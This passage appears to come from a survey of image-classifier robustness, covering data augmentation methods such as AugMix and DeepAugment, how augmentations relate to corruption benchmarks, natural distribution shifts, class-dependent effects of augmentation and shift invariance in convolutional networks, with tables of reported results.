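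In the pseudocode in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), DeepAugment has a 5% chance of drawing new damage to the network's weights at each image, so about 20 images in a row share the same damage. The networks don't need training. In a variant called Noise2Net, Hendrycks and colleagues used random weights and had each block add a scaled distortion to its input. DeepAugment reduced errors on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C.

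### Measuring the similarity of augmentations and corruptions

Excluding the test corruptions from training by name may not be enough to make them unfamiliar. AugMix blends an image with shifted copies of itself, which looks much like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained each CIFAR-10 network with one type of operation and tested it on motion blur. Geometric operations helped a great deal, while colour operations did not help.

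To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues represent every transformation as a point in a feature space. They start from a network trained with standard augmentation only and take the activations of its last hidden layer, $\hat{f}(x)$, as the description of an image x. A transformation t then has the coordinates

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

which is the average change that t causes in the description, over 100 images. Two transformations are close together if they change the network's features in a similar way, even if they alter the pixels by different methods.

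An augmentation scheme generates many transformations and so forms a cloud of points. The obvious measure is the distance from the centre of this cloud to the centre of the corruption's cloud, but it predicts errors badly. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. A few similar examples were enough. They therefore defined the minimal sample distance, which depends only on the closest augmentation:

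$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here $p_a$ is the augmentation scheme, A is a sample of 100,000 transformations drawn from it, and $p_c$ is the corruption, averaged over 100 random instances. As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose the corruption's average is at (3, 4) and a scheme produces transformations at (0, 0), (−3, 3) and (3, 3). The scheme's centre is (0, 2), which is about 3.6 from the corruption's average, but the minimal sample distance is only 1, because the nearest transformation is at (3, 3).

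AugMix's nine operations have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, counting the empty one. Mintun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each subset as its augmentation scheme and measured the error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between the error and the distance from scheme to corruption was above 0.6, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. Brightness was an exception, with little correlation. Schemes with solarising were closer to impulse noise and did better on it, probably because both put bright pixels into the image.

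### ImageNet-C-bar

If much of the augmentations' success on ImageNet-C comes from their similarity to its corruptions, they should help less with corruptions of other kinds. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the image. They generated many candidate benchmarks from these and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. They chose severities at which a network with standard augmentation made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, so that the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, would not simply be harder. They settled this procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed on the new benchmark.

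The table gives the errors of ResNet-50 and the points by which each method reduced them.

| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
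| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its benefit, while AugMix keeps more than half. DeepAugment combined with AugMix also keeps just over half, but its gains vary widely by corruption. The combination cut error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about 2 on "inverse sparkles".

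The new corruptions are not harder in general. Mintun and colleagues checked this with five other models that owed their robustness mainly to architecture, extra data or training procedure rather than augmentation. A small vision transformer made fewer errors on the new corruptions than on the old (41.1% against 44.5%), as did two convolutional networks. A network pre-trained on Instagram photographs, some of which may have been corrupted, did slightly worse on the new ones (39.2% against 38.1%), and the fifth model hardly changed.

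The results still depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely below the standard network's 57.4%. The distance measure also has limitations. It places one of the new noise corruptions far from impulse noise, although the two are conceptually alike, and it doesn't explain the drop for Stylized-ImageNet, which resembles none of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylized training helps mostly with fine, high-frequency patterns, which are rarer in the new set.

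Their results are also encouraging, because a simple operation can protect against many complicated corruptions that resemble it, even when only a small share of the training images are similar to those corruptions. Adding unrelated operations to a scheme does little harm. A broad scheme is therefore more likely to include something close to an unknown corruption, which fits the better results of AugMix and DeepAugment on the new set. Mintun and colleagues recommend that researchers split corruptions as they split images, developing augmentations on one set and testing them on a dissimilar one.

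### Flat minima as an explanation

Similarity helps to predict which corruptions an augmentation will help with. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a more general account of why training on altered copies helps at all. A minimum is a setting of the network's parameters at which the training loss is low. It is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Write θ for the parameters and Δ for a change to them of size at most γ. The sharpness is the largest rise in loss that such a change can cause:

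$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \gamma} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta+\Delta),y) - \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)\big]$$

Yoo and Yoon show that a small change to the image can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the parameters. If augmentation covers all small changes to an image, training keeps the loss low for all of them, and therefore also for the matching changes to the parameters. This makes the minimum flatter. They also derive an upper limit on the error under distribution shift, which is the sum of the training error on augmented images, half of a distance between the two distributions, and a term that shrinks as the augmentation covers a larger neighbourhood.

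This limit is of little use for severe shifts. The distance term does not depend on the augmentation, and it adds nearly 1 to the limit when the two kinds of image are almost perfectly distinguishable, as clean and very noisy photographs are. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the limit then rules out almost nothing. The theory also assumes that augmented images can fall anywhere within some distance of the original. AugMix's outputs cannot fill that neighbourhood, because it varies only a handful of random numbers and even a small CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values.

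Yoo and Yoon used a looser test in their experiments, measuring how many augmented images stay close to the original. The table shows their results for CIFAR-100. RandAugment applies random operations at a common strength, PixMix blends images with structured pictures such as fractals, and StyleAug is a form of style transfer. The sharpness score is one of three they used, and lower means flatter.

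| Training | Augmented images within 0.5 of the original (%) | Sharpness score | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 2.37 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 1.87 | 42.6 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 1.67 | 46.6 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 1.40 | 35.1 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 2.38 | 62.3 |
| StyleAug | 0 | 3.39 | 70.9 |

The three methods that produced at least some nearby images found flatter minima and made fewer errors than standard training. In Yoo and Yoon's own results, denser coverage did not consistently bring larger gains, although they claim it does. PixMix produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix and was more robust on all the corruption benchmarks. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost the same density of images near the original, yet DeepAugment lowered the ImageNet-C error by 12.7 points and AugMix by only 0.03, far less than in earlier experiments. The three measures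 of flatness also disagree, and by one of them DeepAugment had the flattest minimum on CIFAR-100. Flatness is still a plausible part of the explanation, but it does not yet predict which augmentation will work best.

### Training for a known distortion

Developers sometimes know in advance how their images will be degraded, for example by a particular sensor. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, train a network for that specific distortion. They start with two copies of a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. The teacher copy receives clean images and never changes. The student copy receives distorted versions of the same images and learns to reproduce the teacher's representation of the whole image, its representation of each patch, and its attention weights, which determine how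 much each patch contributes to the whole-image representation. The student therefore has a fixed target computed from the clean image, whereas AugMix's consistency loss compares a network's predictions with one another while they are all still changing.

Alexis and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on labeled, distorted images from 100 ImageNet classes. They compared it with a transformer that had the same starting point but was fine-tuned directly, and with an older method built on CLIP.

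| Distortion in training and testing | Direct fine-tuning (%) | CLIP-based method (%) | Student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels blanked out | 78.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 82.6 | 77.5 | 84.6 |
| Heavy Gaussian blur | 80.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Matching the whole-image representation alone came within about 0.7 points of the full method in each case. The CLIP-based method used a different architecture, so direct fine-tuning is the fairer comparison. The results show that much of the information needed for recognition survives very heavy distortion and that clean images help a network learn to extract it. Each distortion needs its own network, and the test images had the same kind of distortion as the training images, so the results don't show robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, and a student trained on blur might still fail on sparkles.

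### Harm to particular classes

Data augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with random crops of increasing strength, up to the usual setting, where a crop can cover as little as 8% of the image. Average accuracy improved, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Such losses can also carry over to other tasks. When the researchers froze the networks and trained linear probes on iNaturalist, a collection of 10,000 kinds of plants and animals, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%.

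Balestriero and colleagues attribute the harm to crops that do not preserve the label. A small piece of a photograph may be enough to identify one object but not another, yet the training label stays the same. In a statistical test with 99% confidence, 2.6% of ImageNet classes failed to benefit from cropping. The figure for a vision transformer was 0.7%, which could be due to chance. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameter values that does not depend on image content, also affects classes differently, and failed to help 15.3% of them in ResNet-50. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the analysis to augmentations that combine several images.

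Part of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored the networks with improved labels that allow several correct answers per photograph. The average drop in accuracy for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and the strongest cropping gave the best result on "barn spider". Some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically indistinguishable, and augmentation only changes which of the two names the network predicts more often.

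However, real errors remained under the improved labels, with 37 classes still losing more than 4 points, compared with 83 under the original labels. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the confusions in the most affected classes, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. About 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow. They explain the mechanism using the example of a car. A tight crop may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car", so the network learns to predict "car" for images of wheels.

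This suggests weakening the crops for cars rather than for wheels. Balestriero and colleagues had tried the opposite, removing cropping from the classes that suffered. When Kirichenko and colleagues replicated this, accuracy on the 50 affected classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%. Weakening the crops for the 50 classes that networks increasingly predicted by mistake raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Mild cropping for every class raised it further, to 59.1%, but lowered overall accuracy by about 2 points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats the problem as a two-player game and reports, from tests on five datasets, that its method limits how much augmentation widens the accuracy gap between classes.

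## Whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural shifts

AugMix and DeepAugment make networks more accurate on simulated corruptions, including some unlike anything in their training. But in practice, images differ from the training set mostly because they come from another place, year or camera. In 2020, two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about whether these gains extend to such images.

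### 204 models under 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with an intervention meant to make them more robust, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet. The conditions covered corruptions, stylized images, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts. Four of the natural shifts used images from a different source: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two more tested consistency by scoring each model on its worst result among neighbouring video frames. The seventh was ImageNet-A.

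For each shift, Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline curve only to the standard models, because including the robust models would have pulled the curve towards them and hidden part of their advantage. Where a test set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, they measured ordinary accuracy on the same classes. The fit was good for ObjectNet (r² = 0.95) but looser for YTBB-Robust (r² = 0.83), whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. For ImageNet-A, they fitted separate lines to models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy, because the filtering had put a kink in the trend.

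Most interventions left models on or near the curve. The main exception was training on more data, but the gains were small. The best of these models on ImageNetV2 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23, so more data alone was not enough. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, or on 125 of its classes, and found no change in effective robustness.

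Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, did better on the consistency tests, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, and on the hardest frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points less accurate on YTBB-Robust.

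Taori and colleagues then asked whether models that are robust to synthetic shifts are also robust to natural ones. The table gives the correlations between the two kinds of robustness across the non-standard models, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

| Effective robustness on | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
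| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Many readers took the study as a negative result for augmentation, and its abstract supports that reading, stating that most current techniques provided no robustness to the natural shifts tested. For example, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when the test images had altered saturation, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On neighbouring video frames, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

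In the detailed results, however, corruption robustness did correlate with robustness on single video frames, and a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points of accuracy on the YTBB-Robust frames. Taori and colleagues rejected the average over many corruptions as a general measure of robustness, but they left open the possibility that robustness to a particular corruption may predict robustness to a particular natural shift.

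### Renditions, blurred photographs and shopfronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that augmentation does help with natural shifts. Besides ImageNet-R, they collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and built two datasets that vary one attribute at a time. StreetView StoreFronts contains images of 20 types of business. Its training images were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and its test images differ in year, camera or country. DeepFashion Remixed contains images of clothes that differ in their size in the picture, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the garment is hidden.

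The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet-50. Simulated blur is the average of ImageNet-C's four kinds.

| Training | ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Simulated blur | Real blur | Shopfronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 56.7 |
| Pre-training on 14 million labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 | |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
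| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 | |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error on renditions by 10.7 points but left the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes almost unchanged, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. Pre-training on about ten times as much labelled data lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points. Pre-training on a billion Instagram images cut a larger network's error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many artworks, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether renditions were a shift for that network.

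The methods rank in nearly the same order on simulated and real blur, which supports using ImageNet-C. The size of the gains carries over less well. The combined augmentations cut error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. AugMix beat pre-training by 5 points on simulated blur and by 0.4 on real blur, so the benchmark seems to overstate the benefit of augmentation.

No method helped on every natural shift. The standard network's error rate was 27.2% on North American shopfronts. Error rates were about twice as high on French ones, and style transfer and DeepAugment raised them further. A different year or an older camera hardly affected any of the networks. On DeepFashion Remixed, the standard network's score fell from 77.6 under familiar conditions to 55.1 under changed ones. The best method reached only 58.3 under changed conditions, about as expected given its higher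 score under familiar ones. The two augmentations together raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 3.9%, while pre-training raised it to 11.4%.

The two papers disagree more about conclusions than about facts. Taori and colleagues tested DeepAugment with AugMix on a ResNet-50 and measured an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. When they excluded adversarially trained models and models trained on more data, they also found a correlation of 0.76 between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues had therefore disproved the general claim that augmentation cannot help with natural shifts, but their own shopfront and clothing results count against using ImageNet-C as a stand-in for all such shifts.

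### Does similarity explain the difference?

Mintun and colleagues suggested that the two papers disagreed because their natural and synthetic tests differed. They had shown that an augmentation helps most with corruptions that change an image in a similar way, and they suggested that the same holds for natural shifts. They did not study real-world corruptions, so this suggestion has to be checked against other researchers' results.

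Much of the evidence fits the idea that augmentation helps with natural shifts that resemble the changes it makes to images. AugMix produces images that look blurred, and it helped with real blur. Style transfer and DeepAugment change colours and textures, and both helped with renditions such as paintings and toys, which differ from real objects in the same ways. None of these methods simulates French shopfronts or chairs seen from below, and they did little for shopfronts or ObjectNet. The benefit of JPEG training on YTBB-Robust may have a similar cause, since online video is compressed.

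Adversarial training fits less well with the idea that gains carry over when the training corruptions resemble the natural shift. One adversarially trained network with layers that filter noise out of its internal features had 22.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, and was 5.7 points more accurate there than its counterpart without the intervention. Yet adversarial perturbations are nearly invisible and do not resemble the paintings in ImageNet-R.

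The similarity between an augmentation and a natural shift is also hard to measure. Mintun and colleagues' distance depends on how a transformation changes the features of a given set of images, but a natural shift has no "before" version of its images. Comparing the average features of paintings and photographs would mix the change of style with differences in subject and composition. So far, the explanation rests on judging by eye, after the results are known, which shifts resemble which augmentations.

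### How closely shifted accuracy follows ordinary accuracy

Miller and colleagues tested how well accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy on shifted ones in more than 3,000 models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. For satellite images from later years, scored on the world region where each model did worst, the R² was 0.98. For wildlife photographs from unfamiliar camera traps, it was only 0.54 among networks trained from scratch, while networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed a separate linear trend with an R² of 0.88. On the satellite images and on a replication of CIFAR-10's test set, networks that were pre-trained and then fine-tuned followed the same trend as the other models.

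Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears at all. Suppose that images are points in a space of d dimensions, and that the two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ with spread σ. A linear classifier separates them with a direction θ. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies σ by γ, and moves the first class's centre by a distance β in a random direction Δ and the other's by the same distance the opposite way. Working out the two accuracies gives

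$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the scale near 0 and 100% much as the logit does. The last factor measures how far θ and Δ point the same way. In a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this factor is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions. What remains is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy scores about 81.5% on shifted data, and one with 95% scores about 87.5%.

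Under the model, the line should break if θ depends on Δ, because the last term no longer vanishes. Miller and colleagues point out that pre-training data may contain information about the shift and so lift a vision model above the line. By the same reasoning, an augmentation that resembles the shift could also do this, as Mintun and colleagues' suggestion would require.

The linear relationship should also weaken when the shift changes the shape of the clouds of data points. Gaussian noise does this because it adds equal variation in every direction, while photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 with ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

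On the tumour slides, networks with equal accuracy at familiar hospitals differed enormously at a new one, and this result has no such simple explanation. Strong augmentation considerably reduced these differences but did not remove them, and pre-training on ImageNet did not restore the trend. Without a trend, developers have to test on the new hospital's slides. Sanyal and colleagues add that spurious features can also reverse the trend by crowding out the more complex features that identify the object.

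### Photographs of screens and prints

Recaptured images, which are new photographs of existing pictures, fall between synthetic corruptions and natural shifts because the camera and lighting cause real changes but the subject stays the same. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used recaptures of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, photographed from a screen under 54 conditions and from paper prints under 162. They tested 44 classifiers, from AlexNet to CLIP models and a vision transformer with nearly 7 billion parameters.

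They asked which pictures to recapture first when physical tests are expensive. For each classifier, they took the clean pictures it classified correctly and applied nine corruptions at two severities. They averaged the probability the classifier gave the correct class over the 18 corrupted versions of each picture, and treated the pictures with the lowest averages as the riskiest. The table shows the share of all failures a tester finds by recapturing only the riskiest 20% of pictures under mild conditions. Choosing the same number of pictures at random would find 20% of the failures.

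| Ranking by | Screen failures found (%) | Print failures found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability under 18 corruptions | 67 | 45 |
| Average probability under 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60 | 37 |
| Confidence on the clean picture | 58 | 36 |

To check whether a picture's own corruption responses mattered, Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class. The original scores ranked a picture that failed as riskier than one that survived in about 85% of comparisons for screens and 80% for prints. With the borrowed scores, this fell to 55% and 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Under the most extreme print conditions, where the classifiers averaged less than 20% accuracy, even the original scores did hardly better than chance, at 51%.

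These results show that the pictures on which a classifier is fragile under simulated corruption tend to be the ones it gets wrong after a physical change, but they do not show which classifiers are robust. Wei and colleagues studied that separately by predicting each classifier's accuracy on mild recaptures from the results of classifiers in other groups. Tracking individual pictures was much less useful for this prediction.

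Predictions from clean accuracy alone were off by an average of 4.87 points for screens and 6.62 for prints. Adding ordinary summaries, such as average accuracy and confidence on corrupted images, reduced these errors by 2.18 and 3.58 points. Wei and colleagues then added summaries that, unlike the ordinary ones, require comparing results on each image before and after corruption, such as how often a classifier changed its answer. Compared with the fullest set of ordinary summaries, this lowered the error for prints from 3.35 to 2.25 points but raised it for screens from 2.88 to 3.00.

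Corruption tests were thus more informative about recaptures than Taori and colleagues found them to be about ImageNetV2. The similarity between recaptures and synthetic corruptions would explain this, since both change an image's quality and not its subject. However, part of the improvement may come from confidence on clean images, which the added summaries also included.

### From one strength of a shift to the next

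The ranking failed on extreme prints, which raises the question of how far any result holds when the same kind of shift gets stronger. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise at ten evenly spaced levels to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise, using standard training and more than 20 methods designed to help networks cope with new kinds of data. For each method, they picked the three networks that did best at level 4 and tested them at higher levels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for a small convolutional network and for ResNet-50. CAD, Mixup between domains and spectral decoupling are three of the methods designed for new kinds of data.

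| Network and training | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, standard | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Small network, Mixup between domains | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

More noise causes more errors, so the changes in ranking matter more than the drops in accuracy. CAD beat Mixup at level 4 but lost to it by more than 10 points at level 6. The two ResNet-50s were almost equal at level 4 and nearly 22 points apart at level 6. ImageNet-C's usual score averages over five severities and would hide such differences.

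Robustness to a strong shift does not always extend to milder ones. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled the noise levels in between. But networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits did not reliably handle moderate rotations, and at the mildest angles they could do worse than those trained only on upright digits. For rotation, at least, developers may need training examples across the whole range they expect.

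Li and colleagues also tested CLIP, whose models are the large exception to the baseline curve on natural shifts. On clean test digits, a linear probe trained on clean digits matched a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. At the weakest noise level, the CLIP model with the same architecture was already more than 40 points behind. The researchers suspect that such noise is very rare in CLIP's training data. Digits are an unusual task for CLIP, but its models also lost more accuracy than ImageNet-trained ones when the researchers added noise to photographs of 15 kinds of bird.

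## Small displacements of an image and whether invariance is built in or learned

People cannot see a one-pixel shift in a photograph, and for decades researchers expected the design of convolutional networks to make them insensitive to it too. Kunihiko Fukushima argued this in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of these networks. Convolution is equivariant to displacement, so a layer's map of responses moves with the image. Many modern networks then average each map over all positions before they classify the image. This average doesn't depend on where the responses lie, so the classifier should be invariant to displacement.

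### How downsampling breaks the argument

The argument assumes that every layer keeps all positions. To save computation, most networks use a stride of two in some layers, keeping only every second value. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) uses a row of eight values to illustrate the problem, treating the row as a loop so that the last value is next to the first. A max-pooling layer takes the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour, then keeps every second result.

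| Step | Original signal | Moved by one step |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of each neighbouring pair | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Every second value, after blurring | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

In the third row, the average is 0.5 for the original signal and 1 for the moved one, even though both signals contain the same pattern. Aliasing causes this difference. When a pattern has finer detail than the remaining values can represent, the detail shows up as a false coarse pattern that depends on where the sampling starts. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

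Exact invariance is guaranteed only for displacements that are multiples of the network's total stride. In InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, the total is 60 in each direction. Only one displacement in 3,600 therefore qualifies, as Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

### How often one pixel changes the answer

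Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on pairs of images made from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the two images in each pair differing only by a one-pixel shift. In one test they cut a random square from the photograph and moved the cut by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. A ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library changed its top answer for 6% of the cropped images and 20% of the shrunken ones, and one from the Keras library did so for 14% and 29%. The shifts were not chosen to fool the networks, as they would be in an adversarial attack.

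These networks had seen many displaced images because they had trained on random crops, but they had learned invariance mainly for images that resemble ImageNet photographs, which tend to show objects at a typical size and position. Nearly every picture of a Tibetan terrier, for example, is a centred close-up of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test image was by comparing it with its ten most similar training images. A one-pixel displacement almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Mintun and colleagues later found a similar limit for corruptions.

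### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding values. The last row of the table above shows the result when each value is first replaced by a weighted average of itself (weight 2) and its two neighbours (weight 1 each). The retained values still differ between the two positions, but both sets now average 0.75.

Zhang added such filters to standard networks and measured consistency, the share of cases where a network gives the same answer for two random displacements of an image. With a filter five values wide, ResNet-50's consistency on ImageNet rose from 89.20% to 91.31% and its accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04%. Without a filter, ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, reached 89.81% consistency and 77.37% accuracy. The filter also lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.4 to 73.4 and reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions.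 This improvement is much smaller than AugMix's, but it required no change to the training images.

Zhang compared the filter with training on displaced images, using a VGG network on CIFAR-10. The unmodified network had a consistency of 88.1%. Training on displaced images raised this to 96.6%, the widest filter alone raised it to 98.1%, and the two together raised it to 98.8%. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of the five-value filter, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The training loss penalizes wrong answers but does not directly penalize a less smooth filter.

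Blurring doesn't restore exact invariance. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on shrunken photographs, one-pixel displacements still changed about 15% of the predictions. They attribute this to the thresholds between layers, which set low values to zero and so create new sharp edges. Suppose the five-value filter spreads a single spike into 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value gives either 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on the spike's position. Both sum to 8, but if the next layer passes on only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6.

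### Choosing which values to keep

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, solve this by changing which values the network keeps. With a stride of two, a network can keep either the values in even positions or those in odd positions, and moving the signal by one step swaps the two sets. Ordinary networks always keep the even set. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, instead keeps the set whose squared values have the larger sum. In Zhang's example it keeps 1 1 1 1 wherever the signal starts. An image has four such sets. Because the network keeps the same values for the original and the moved signal, apart from a displacement, later thresholds affect both equally.

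An 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet without displaced images gave these results:

| Downsampling | Consistency (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.39 | 64.88 |
| Five-value blur | 87.88 | 66.85 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 67.05 |

The perfect score depends on an artificial displacement in which pixels that leave one edge of the image return at the opposite edge. When a real camera moves, new content enters the picture. With ordinary image borders and random crops on CIFAR-10, adaptive sampling raised the same network's consistency from 90.81% to 95.12%, about the same as blurring (95.13%). Using both raised it to 96.25%.

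The clearest advantage of built-in invariance appeared on unfamiliar images. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down and again used displacements that wrapped around the edges. The consistency of a network trained on displaced images fell from 97.84% to 84.94%, while that of a network with adaptive sampling stayed at 100%. Yet both networks classified only about 45% of the upside-down images correctly, so a network can be perfectly invariant to displacement and still fail under other changes to the image.

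### Measuring learned equivariance

Vision transformers have much less built-in equivariance than convolutional networks, so whatever they have must come largely from training. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how much they learn. Write f for a network or one of its layers, and $T_t$ for the operation that moves an image by t pixels. The Lie derivative is

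$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T_{-t}\,f(T_t\,x) - f(x)}{t}$$

The formula compares the original output with the output obtained by moving the image slightly, applying f and moving the result back. The difference is zero if f is perfectly equivariant. A whole classifier outputs class scores, which have no position to move back, so the derivative is the rate at which the scores change as the image moves. The local equivariance error is the average of $\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\|^2/d$ over many images, where d is the number of outputs.

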